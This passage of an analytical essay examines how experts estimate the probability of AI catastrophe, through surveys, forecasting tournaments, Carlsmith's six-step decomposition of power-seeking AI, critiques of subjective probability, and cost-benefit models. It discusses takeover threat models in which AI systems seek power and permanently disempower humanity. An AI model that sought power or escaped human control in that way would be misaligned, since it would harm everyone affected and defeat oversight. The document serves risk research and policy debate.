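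*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent, without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. He could believe this and still think extinction unlikely if he expects governments to intervene.

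People who state a probability of AI catastrophe rarely show how they got it, and some don't much trust their own figure. In *p(doom)*, Marcus quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who worked through a long calculation in a talk, arrived at 19 percent, and warned her audience that she might change the figure the next day. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the probability at 10 percent at least and considers that absurdly high. Nanda spoke in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which found people through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample.

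### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has tried since 2016 to find out what AI researchers in general believe. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals or at leading conferences. It asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers.

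AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median on the same question had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers said 1 percent or less and another quarter said 25 percent or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

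Respondents' answers changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a small group changes its mind. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording. In the new edition, 51 percent did, with three wordings combined. The mean rose by only about two points.

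The respondents also may not represent the field well. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent. It combined the answers on extinction from 1,489 people, and about 760 of them gave at least a 10 percent chance. Those 760 are about 4 percent of the people invited. The true share among AI researchers is surely higher, because many nonrespondents must think the same, but nobody knows how many.

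When Grace (2024) presented the previous edition in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the invitation. In the peer-reviewed version of that survey, Korzekwa and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias less of a concern for characteristics that AI Impacts could look up for everyone it invited, but it can't rule out a difference in opinions, because nobody knows what the people who didn't answer think. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, argues that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings.

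The sample may also be biased in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the venues from which it collected addresses. An audience can also be much more worried than the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent when asked nearly the same question beforehand. They had chosen to attend, and the organizers had added a condition about AI advancing "unimpeded", so the two surveys aren't directly comparable.

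### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts also asks when AI will reach certain levels, and the answers differ by decades depending on the wording. In the latest edition, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that it will be possible to automate every occupation by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close together. The gap was even larger in the 2023 survey, when the dates were 2047 and 2116.

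The extinction question has a similar problem. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, and their median answer was 10 percent. The median was 5 percent for the same outcome caused by AI advances of any kind, which must be at least as likely because it includes loss of control. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. The median may have been higher for the narrower question because a specific story is easier to imagine than a general category.

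Asking for odds instead of percentages can have a far larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked college graduates about the risk of human extinction as part of its research for a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median was a few percent when they answered in percentages, but below 1 in 10 million when they gave odds in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of other rare events. Some of the difference may be due to the examples rather than the format. AI researchers' answers may depend less on the format than the public's do, but 5 and 10 percent are also figures someone might write to mean "small but serious".

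Answers to a clear question can still be misreported. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23 percent. According to a later note to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the first version of the report presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after a reader complained. The two are different, since someone could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid.

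Researchers' answers also depend on whether the interviewer mentions extinction. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio cites, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can believe there is a 10 percent chance of disaster and still worry more about something else. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how AI Impacts framed its extinction question.

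The meaning of "catastrophe" varies even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. The experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed over a million people or cost over 100 billion dollars, so a bad cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

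*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the median answer was 10 percent. More reasoning barely changed the estimates. The result adds little evidence about the danger, since the models learned from text in which people discuss these very figures.

### Tournaments and panels

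In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants had months to think and argue before giving their final estimates. They included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave an estimate indistinguishable from zero on the institute's graph.

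The institute offered money for persuading others, but few participants changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. The two sides had read each other's arguments, so ignorance of them doesn't explain the gap.

Superforecasters have the better general record, which is a reason to prefer their estimate of 0.38 percent. But on the tournament's short-term AI questions that have since been resolved, they did no better than the AI experts. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median AI expert gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, though the experts were somewhat closer. This is evidence about how well they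 predict what AI can do, but not about how well they predict what would happen to humanity if AI became much more capable.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a different outcome, in which AI causes the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate results for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the medians for this century with those from the earlier surveys.

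| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Not stated | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | 10% |

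The experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. The institute describes this as a fivefold increase, but for 2030 the medians were 0.08 and 1 percent, a more than twelvefold increase. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a tenth of humanity had died.

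Separate figures for each scenario help show whether experts disagree about how dangerous a scenario is or how likely it is, while a single p(doom) combines the two. Suppose two experts both accept the medians of 2 and 10 percent and think that one of the two scenarios will come true. If the first gives rapid progress a 25 percent chance, her overall figure is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4 percent. If the second gives it a 75 percent chance, his is 8 percent. The figures differ only because the experts disagree about how quickly AI will improve, and they may find out by 2030 who was right.

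### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith took this idea further in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He split the path to disaster by 2070 into six steps and estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems that plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
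| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's result was therefore about 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are his own judgments, and small differences in them compound. Lowering each of the six probabilities by ten percentage points would give 1.6 percent, while raising each by ten, with the last capped at 100 percent, would give 12.7 percent. Reviewers who put their own numbers into the same steps got results from far below 1 percent to above 50 percent.

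Splitting up a question can also introduce errors. The fourth probability applies to a world in which people have already built strategic AI systems and have found safe ones much harder to make. Someone who pictures today's world instead will probably give too low a number, and if she does this at several steps, her final probability will be much too low. The product covers only this one path and leaves out, for example, a person who deliberately uses AI to make a biological weapon.

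Aryeh Englander, who was writing his dissertation on such calculations, says in a comment on Marcus's essay that they let economists estimate the steps about incentives and machine-learning researchers estimate the technical ones. He adds that it is hard to know whether the list of steps leaves out something major. I think the main benefit is that critics can say which step they reject, which they can't do with a bare "5 percent."

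### No reference class and no theory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think none of these methods produces a number governments should use. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could convince a skeptic and argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

A forecaster could base a probability on a reference class, a group of similar past cases like the ones insurers count. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing one always takes some intuition. But the classes proposed for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

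A forecaster without past cases could still rely on a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and no comparable theory exists for either. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their numbers and found speculation rather than models. One example was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident.

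A reader of the essay adds that nobody knows what to hold fixed when estimating the risk from AI. Forecasters can calculate the risk from asteroids by assuming that no one tries to deflect them. The equivalent assumption for AI would be that companies make their systems more powerful but not more controllable, which is unrealistic because customers want products that do what they are told. Forecasters who don't state their assumptions may therefore mean different things by their probabilities. A commenter on Hanania's article similarly says that some people who give low estimates probably assume governments will restrict AI.

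Narayanan and Kapoor think that only subjective probability remains, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They say that they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends stating degrees of belief about unique events, and that they don't object to forecasts of AI risk as an academic exercise. But they argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a number that nobody can justify to those people.

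The defense of subjective probability is sound, within limits. A degree of belief can make sense for a unique event, and someone who refuses to give a number is still making a judgment about the risk. A government that lets companies release increasingly capable models has accepted whatever risk it thinks there is, and citizens can't dispute its estimate if it never states one.

Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They reply that 15 percent is about a thousand times the figure they would call techno-optimistic, which implies about 0.015 percent. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a claim about likelihood in the same unprecedented situation. Another reader asks how they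 can be confident of this if the uncertainty is as deep as they say.

### A track record that nobody can build

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record may not be reason enough to trust a forecaster who can't explain her numbers, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. If someone who has called many elections correctly announces without evidence that aliens will land within a year, nobody should prepare for a landing because of that record.

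They add a thought experiment to show that even a long record would not expose a forecaster who greatly exaggerates the probability of rare events. Two forecasters, F and G, judge many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1 percent, which is ten thousand times too high. How many forecasts from each would we need for a 95 percent chance that F has the better score?

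Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's score on an event is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. F and G differ on only 1 percent of events. F's average advantage on those events is about 0.0025, so over all events it is about 0.000025. Luck typically changes the score on a single event by about 0.3. Averaging over N events reduces this variation to 0.3 ÷ √N, so it takes roughly 150 million events to bring it down to the size of F's advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor put the number at about a hundred million. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it is about a trillion.

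They conclude that systematic overestimates of rare events are "empirically undetectable". That is too strong, because their numbers depend on F and G judging different sets of events. If both judge the same events, most of the random variation cancels out, and by my calculation about 100,000 forecasts are enough to detect the overestimates. If they judge only events with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 are enough. Someone could discover this way that a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare storms or equipment failures. But the conclusion holds for AI, because there is no reference class of a thousand events that resemble human extinction.

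Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, makes a related criticism in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong. If everyone is alive in ten years, that won't refute Hubinger's figure, which allows for a nearly 90 percent chance of survival. A single forecast of a 10 percent chance of rain can't be refuted by a dry day either, but a weather forecaster makes hundreds of such forecasts, so we can check how often it rained. Very high figures with a near date are easier to test. If one person gave extinction by 2036 a probability of 99 percent and another gave it 1 percent, survival would favor the second by 99 to 1.

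### Too high or too low?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the stated probabilities are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then they work among others who believe the same. In the AI safety community, stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules push forecasters toward higher estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0 receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to choose the upper end of her range.

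The argument about scoring rules is weaker than the one about who becomes an AI researcher. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. Her best single number is the average, about 5 percent, which is half the higher figure but 500 times the lower one. That is the right figure for calculating her expected loss, so she isn't exaggerating. But it hides her uncertainty, because someone who was quite sure of 5 percent would give the same answer. Axios notes that inside AI companies, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

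The numbers could also be too low. Marcus, who doesn't expect humans to go extinct soon, points out that being unable to estimate the danger doesn't protect us from it. Our failure to imagine how AI could kill everyone isn't reassuring either, since some people couldn't imagine heavier-than-air flight. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, and that they leave them out because those who want to restrict freedom have to justify their numbers. Who has the burden of proof doesn't affect whether the numbers are too high or too low.

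The forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad give some reason to worry that the stated probabilities of catastrophe are too low. Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than there was, and the experts on the 2026 panel think that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. If forecasters still underestimate the speed of progress, their overall figures for catastrophe will be too low unless they also overestimate the danger at each speed, and no event so far could show whether they do.

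Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe are therefore subjective and based on unusually little evidence. Knight's manufacturer, who estimated how likely his own judgment was to be right, had at least seen other factories succeed and fail. The figures are good evidence that many well-informed people don't consider the danger negligible, but they can't establish whether the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent. When the scenarios are stated, the figures also show what people disagree about.

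## Do decisions about AI depend on the stated probability?

An estimate too imprecise to separate a 1 percent risk from a 10 percent risk could still guide decisions, as long as the people who rely on it would choose differently if the risk were 0.01 percent. Critics of AI forecasts suspect that people who want to ban advanced AI, or to build it first, would want the same thing at almost any probability, and that they quote a figure mainly because it sounds authoritative. If the critics are right, the figure is used to justify acting on a mere possibility, as the 1 percent was in Cheney's doctrine.

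This criticism applies to much of the political debate, but not to the economists who have put such probabilities into models, and it can be unfair to people who support cheap precautions.

### Fears turned into numbers and back

In their essay for Normal Tech, Narayanan and Kapoor say that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and that policymakers, most of whom have little training in handling very small or very large numbers, turn those numbers back into vague fears. On this account, the number adds nothing to the original fear. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept the figures as a signal that some experts think the risk is significant, but they doubt that numbers are useful even for that, because people interpret the same number so differently.

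Carlsmith, who split the path to disaster into six steps, had a more modest purpose than calculating or licensing a decision. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he says he gives numbers because they communicate his best guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. This works for readers who look at the steps, but most people hear only the final figure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls p(doom) a serious metric that policymakers use to express their view of the risk, but says there is no standard method for calculating it.

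Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and found that calculations of probabilities and dates were very common. They argue that numbers seem objective and impartial, and make the people who use them look like experts who can predict the future. They also argue that when a researcher claims some measure would reduce the risk by a certain percentage, readers will conclude that somebody ought to take it, even if the researcher doesn't say so.

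The review is good evidence that researchers like to quantify the risk, but Bareis and colleagues read papers and did not test how people react to them, so the psychological effect is still a hypothesis. The hidden instruction also depends on the measure's cost, and readers can ask what that is. One of the review's examples is Alexey Turchin's proposal for a 5 percent limit on the cumulative probability that powerful AI has been created. Someone who sets such a limit has said what probability would change their mind.

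Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are more concerned with the language of security than with numbers. They draw on securitization theory, from international relations, which holds that leaders who successfully present something as a threat to a state's survival gain permission to use exceptional measures. Hobson and Corry ask what happens when humanity replaces the state and risks replace threats. In their usage, a threat leads directly to harm, like an army at the border, while a risk consists of conditions that make harm possible later. Such conditions are far more numerous than direct threats, so emergency measures could spread much further. They warn that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", about technologies that could let a few people destroy civilization, leads towards worldwide surveillance and preemptive policing.

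This is close to what Amoore says about borders, though neither group of critics uses her terms. Her idea of the data derivative can be extended to p(doom). A border guard sees a flag without the rule behind it, and a senator hears "10 percent" without the period it covers, the definition of doom or the assumptions behind it. The comparison is imperfect, because a flag comes with a response, such as a second search, and "10 percent" does not. Whoever quotes the figure has to add the response, and we can ask whether they would have added the same one to a different figure.

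Sometimes a conclusion about AI risk doesn't depend on likelihood because of how it is worded. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defines a risk as a nonzero probability that something will go wrong. He considers whether a superintelligent AI might discover objective moral truths and act on them, which would make it less dangerous. He decides that this lowers the probability of a catastrophe but not to zero, so AI still poses an existential risk. That conclusion is possibilistic, since under his definition only a proof of safety could refute it. But Häggström recognizes that "nonzero" suggests something tiny, and adds that his own estimate for the next hundred years is around 10 percent, so his worry about AI evidently rests on more than possibility.

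Critics of the warnings often argue about likelihood too. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records two speakers who reject the idea of assigning a probability to AI doom. Five speakers say that other catastrophic threats outweigh it, partly because an AI takeover is speculative or distant by comparison. That argument requires some view of how likely a takeover is.

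### When a different probability would not matter

Someone who supports the same policy at very different probabilities may have done the arithmetic correctly. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and a precaution that costs 1 would cut that loss by a tenth. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, the expected benefit is p × 1,000 × 0.1, or 100p. This exceeds the cost when p is above 1 percent, which is the precaution's break-even probability. In general,

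break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of the loss prevented).

The 2022 forecasting tournament produced medians of 0.38 percent for superforecasters and 3 percent for AI experts. If the two groups apply their medians to precautions that differ only in cost, they reach these conclusions:

| Cost of the precaution | Break-even probability | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
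| 1 | 1% | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 10 | 10% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

The groups disagree only about the precaution that costs 1. They could argue about extinction for months, as they did in the tournament, without changing what either group should think of the other two precautions. A supporter of the cheapest precaution can reasonably say that she doesn't care whether the risk is 0.38 or 3 percent. But she should stop supporting it if the risk is 0.01 percent, because it would then cost ten times its expected benefit. If she would still support it at that risk, and even at one in a billion, the probability really doesn't influence her decision.

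Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the same reasoning. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Such policies have a break-even probability of practically zero, because their other benefits justify them. For example, a law that makes companies protect their models from theft might be worth having for commercial reasons alone.

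The share of the loss that a precaution prevents matters as much as the probability, but people argue about it much less. If the precaution that costs 1 prevents only a hundredth of the loss, its break-even probability rises from 1 to 10 percent. A person with a p(doom) of 50 percent has no reason to support a measure that wouldn't work. If restrictions on AI development would increase the risk of extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a higher p(doom) could even be a reason to oppose them. So even a reliable stated probability of doom can't settle a decision by itself.

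### Economic models that use the probability

The economist Charles Jones has done the kind of calculation that critics say is missing. His paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) includes a deliberately simple model in which AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent risk of human extinction each year. Society must decide when to stop using AI, and stopping ends both the growth and the risk.

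Jones gives well-being today a value of 6, where 0 means that life is no better than death. In one version of the model, each year of growth adds 0.1 to well-being but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. The expected loss from that risk is 1 percent of well-being at the time, or 0.06 at the start, so going ahead is worthwhile. The expected loss rises as people get richer. After 40 years, well-being has reached 10, the expected loss equals the gain from another year of growth, and people should stop. By then they are about 55 times as rich if they have survived, and the chance that they have gone extinct is 33 percent.

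If the risk is 2 percent a year, the first year brings a loss of 0.12 and a gain of only 0.1, so society should never start. Jones also finds that people for whom extra income loses value more quickly should stop much sooner. His assumptions give the following results for three levels of risk.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Years of AI use if income loses value slowly | Total risk | Years of AI use if income loses value quickly | Total risk |
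|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Hubinger's figure of 10 percent within a decade is about 1.05 percent a year. On these assumptions, he should want to use AI for about 35 years or for about 4, depending on how much he values becoming rich. Society should never start using AI if the risk is above about 1.7 percent a year, or 15 percent a decade, so it matters greatly whether the ten-year risk is 10 or 20 percent. Jones also shows that people should accept much larger risks if AI cures diseases and lengthens their lives, since without AI they will die anyway. His inputs are illustrations rather than forecasts, and a real society may find it much harder to stop using AI than his model assumes.

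Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from what Americans pay to avoid other dangers. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly 10 million dollars. By that standard, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than US output per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that is 5,000 dollars a year, or about 6 percent of output. If the risk is 0.01 percent, the same calculation gives 50 dollars a year. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

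These sums assume that the money removes the danger entirely. Jones's fuller model allows for spending that achieves less, and he concludes that spending at least 1 percent of output a year can be justified even if we give no weight to future generations.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They think that measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing the US government up to 400 billion dollars over ten years, would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. On that estimate, the measures would save 330,000 of about 330 million Americans on average. Each life saved would cost 1.2 million dollars, far below the 10 million that agencies accept elsewhere.

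The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. The superforecasters' median estimate of AI risk is 0.38 percent by 2100, or about 0.05 percent per decade if spread evenly, so anyone who accepts it can't believe that the measures would remove 0.1 points of risk from AI alone. But if a life is valued at 10 million dollars, the package would break even if it reduced the risk by only 0.012 points. It could do that by removing a quarter of the AI risk that superforecasters expect, even if the measures on pandemics and nuclear war had no effect.

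*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also calculates how much a planner should pay to bring the probability of doom down to zero. Its inputs are rough guesses based loosely on what experts have said, and the paper makes no predictions from them. All these calculations share the weakness of relying on subjective probabilities. A model can't make those probabilities more reliable, but it does show who should change their mind, and about what, if the figure turns out to be wrong. The conclusions depend on how likely catastrophe is, so they don't justify action regardless of the probability. None of these works gives an example of a government basing a decision on such a model.

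### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God's existence is very unlikely, because the reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in parts of the AI safety community. Some people regard extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent the lives of everyone who might ever be born. On that view, preventing it would always have to be everyone's top priority.

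In the break-even formula, the probability needed to justify a precaution falls as the possible loss grows. If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a tenth of the loss, the break-even probability is 1 percent for a loss of 1,000 and one in 100 million for a loss of a billion. If the loss is infinite, the break-even probability is zero, and the bare possibility of a catastrophe justifies any precaution that might help. Someone who multiplies probabilities by losses, as the textbook recommends, can therefore end up with possibilistic reasoning.

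*Endgame Philosophy*, a critical reading of Bostrom, objects to his related claim that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes of the past are "mere ripples". If only extinction and permanent ruin count, a war that is certain to kill millions can rank below an AI disaster that probably won't happen.

Defenders of the warnings usually reply that their probabilities aren't tiny. Nobody would call it Pascal's wager to avoid a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing, and Häggström's estimate for AI is about the same. This is a good answer to the charge that the whole case rests on a tiny chance, but it depends on the 10 percent being roughly right, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, have a stronger reply, because their calculations don't depend on counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley deliberately avoid the argument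 from future generations because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today that no democracy would accept.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the problem remains even if only people alive today count. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1 percent risk would justify drastic steps such as stopping AI development, so a government should be sure that the 1 percent estimate is right. I think they are right about the stakes, but the argument is now an ordinary dispute about whether an estimate is good enough to justify a drastic decision, and no longer a case of Pascal's wager.

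Treating extinction as an infinite loss doesn't favor caution either. A ban on advanced AI might leave humanity unable to stop a future pandemic, and if there is any chance that the pandemic would cause extinction, the expected loss from the ban is infinite too. The calculation then can't rank banning AI against allowing it. Schneier made the same objection to worst-case thinking about Iraq.

### Experiments on neglected probabilities

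Even people who are given a reliable probability may put little weight on it. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked participants how much they would pay to avoid different risks. To avoid losing 20 dollars, the median participant would pay 1 dollar if the chance was 1 percent and 18 dollars if it was 99 percent. To avoid a short, painful electric shock, the median participant would pay 7 dollars at 1 percent and 10 dollars at 99 percent, an increase of less than half for a probability 99 times as high.

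They found the same for pleasant outcomes in another experiment. When participants chose between 50 dollars and a kiss from their favorite film star, 70 percent took the money. When the choice was between a 1 percent chance of each, 65 percent preferred the chance of the kiss. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that probability matters less when an outcome arouses strong feelings.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this "probability neglect" in a 2002 article of that title. In an experiment he reported there, law students said what they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer. When the risk was ten times as high, they offered only about two or three times as much. Sunstein argued that such neglect leads the public to demand excessive protection against vivid dangers, including terrorism, and that governments often give in.

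The low price of a precaution doesn't explain these answers, because the most that someone should pay to avoid a risk ought to rise roughly in line with its probability, as it nearly did for the 20 dollars. If extinction arouses stronger feelings than an electric shock, we should expect the public to react to a p(doom) of 1 percent much as it would to one of 10 percent. But these experiments used small sums and mostly imaginary choices, none was about AI, and probability still had some effect. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people can also make the opposite mistake of treating every small probability as "insignificantly small".

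### The one-sentence statement and Lina Khan's 15 percent

The best-known warning about AI, a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives no probability. Its many signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree strongly with the statement but call it "admirably blunt" because it doesn't present a worry as a measurement.

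That sentence gives no probability, so people who would never have agreed on one could all sign it, whether their p(doom) was 1 percent or 50 percent. Likelihood still matters somewhat, because the sentence ranks the risk with pandemics, and nobody who put it at one in a billion could honestly do that. The sentence also proposes no measure, so a signatory could want more money for research or a worldwide ban, which have very different break-even probabilities. Anyone who cites the statement in support of a particular law still has to show that the law's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

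Bareis and colleagues think such warnings are already turning into policy. They mention that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament in September 2023, and that the Commission chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed it, to lead a working group on rules for AI. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped write a bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. The speech, the appointment and the failed bill are signs that politicians are paying attention, but they are fairly weak evidence that the warnings authorized anything exceptional.

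Nobody used Lina Khan's "techno-optimistic" 15 percent to make a decision. Taken literally, it would justify all three precautions in the table above, including the one that costs 10, which both the superforecasters and the AI experts should reject. Someone who believed the figure would be unlikely to treat it as good news. Khan presumably meant that she was more hopeful than many people, and "fairly hopeful" would have done as well. The figure didn't authorize any action either, and if it had any effect, it was to reassure people.

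### The controversy of September 2026

Jacob Coxon had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In early September 2026 he resigned and accused both companies on X of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. The post gave no probability. According to Axios, it had more than 110 million views within days.

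Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and added his figure of more than 10 percent within ten years. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him saying that the company is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. Axios reports that his reply made the warning far more explosive. We can't tell how much of that effect came from the number, because the person who gave it was the head of a safety team and also admitted that his company had no solution.

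The qualifications attracted less attention. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports a follow-up in which Hubinger called the risk from current models "low" and said he was worried about AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. Coxon made the same distinction in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, where he tells CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction". A reader who saw only "10 percent" could easily have thought that current chatbots were the danger.

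According to Axios, the uproar arose because AI researchers may use such numbers as shorthand for uncertainty, while everyone else hears a safety alarm. Almost nobody would accept such odds from an airplane or a drug, and Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison is a little unfair, since aircraft safety is judged from millions of recorded flights. But Hubinger did say "I personally think", and if he meant the figure as a degree of belief, the public was right to find it shocking.

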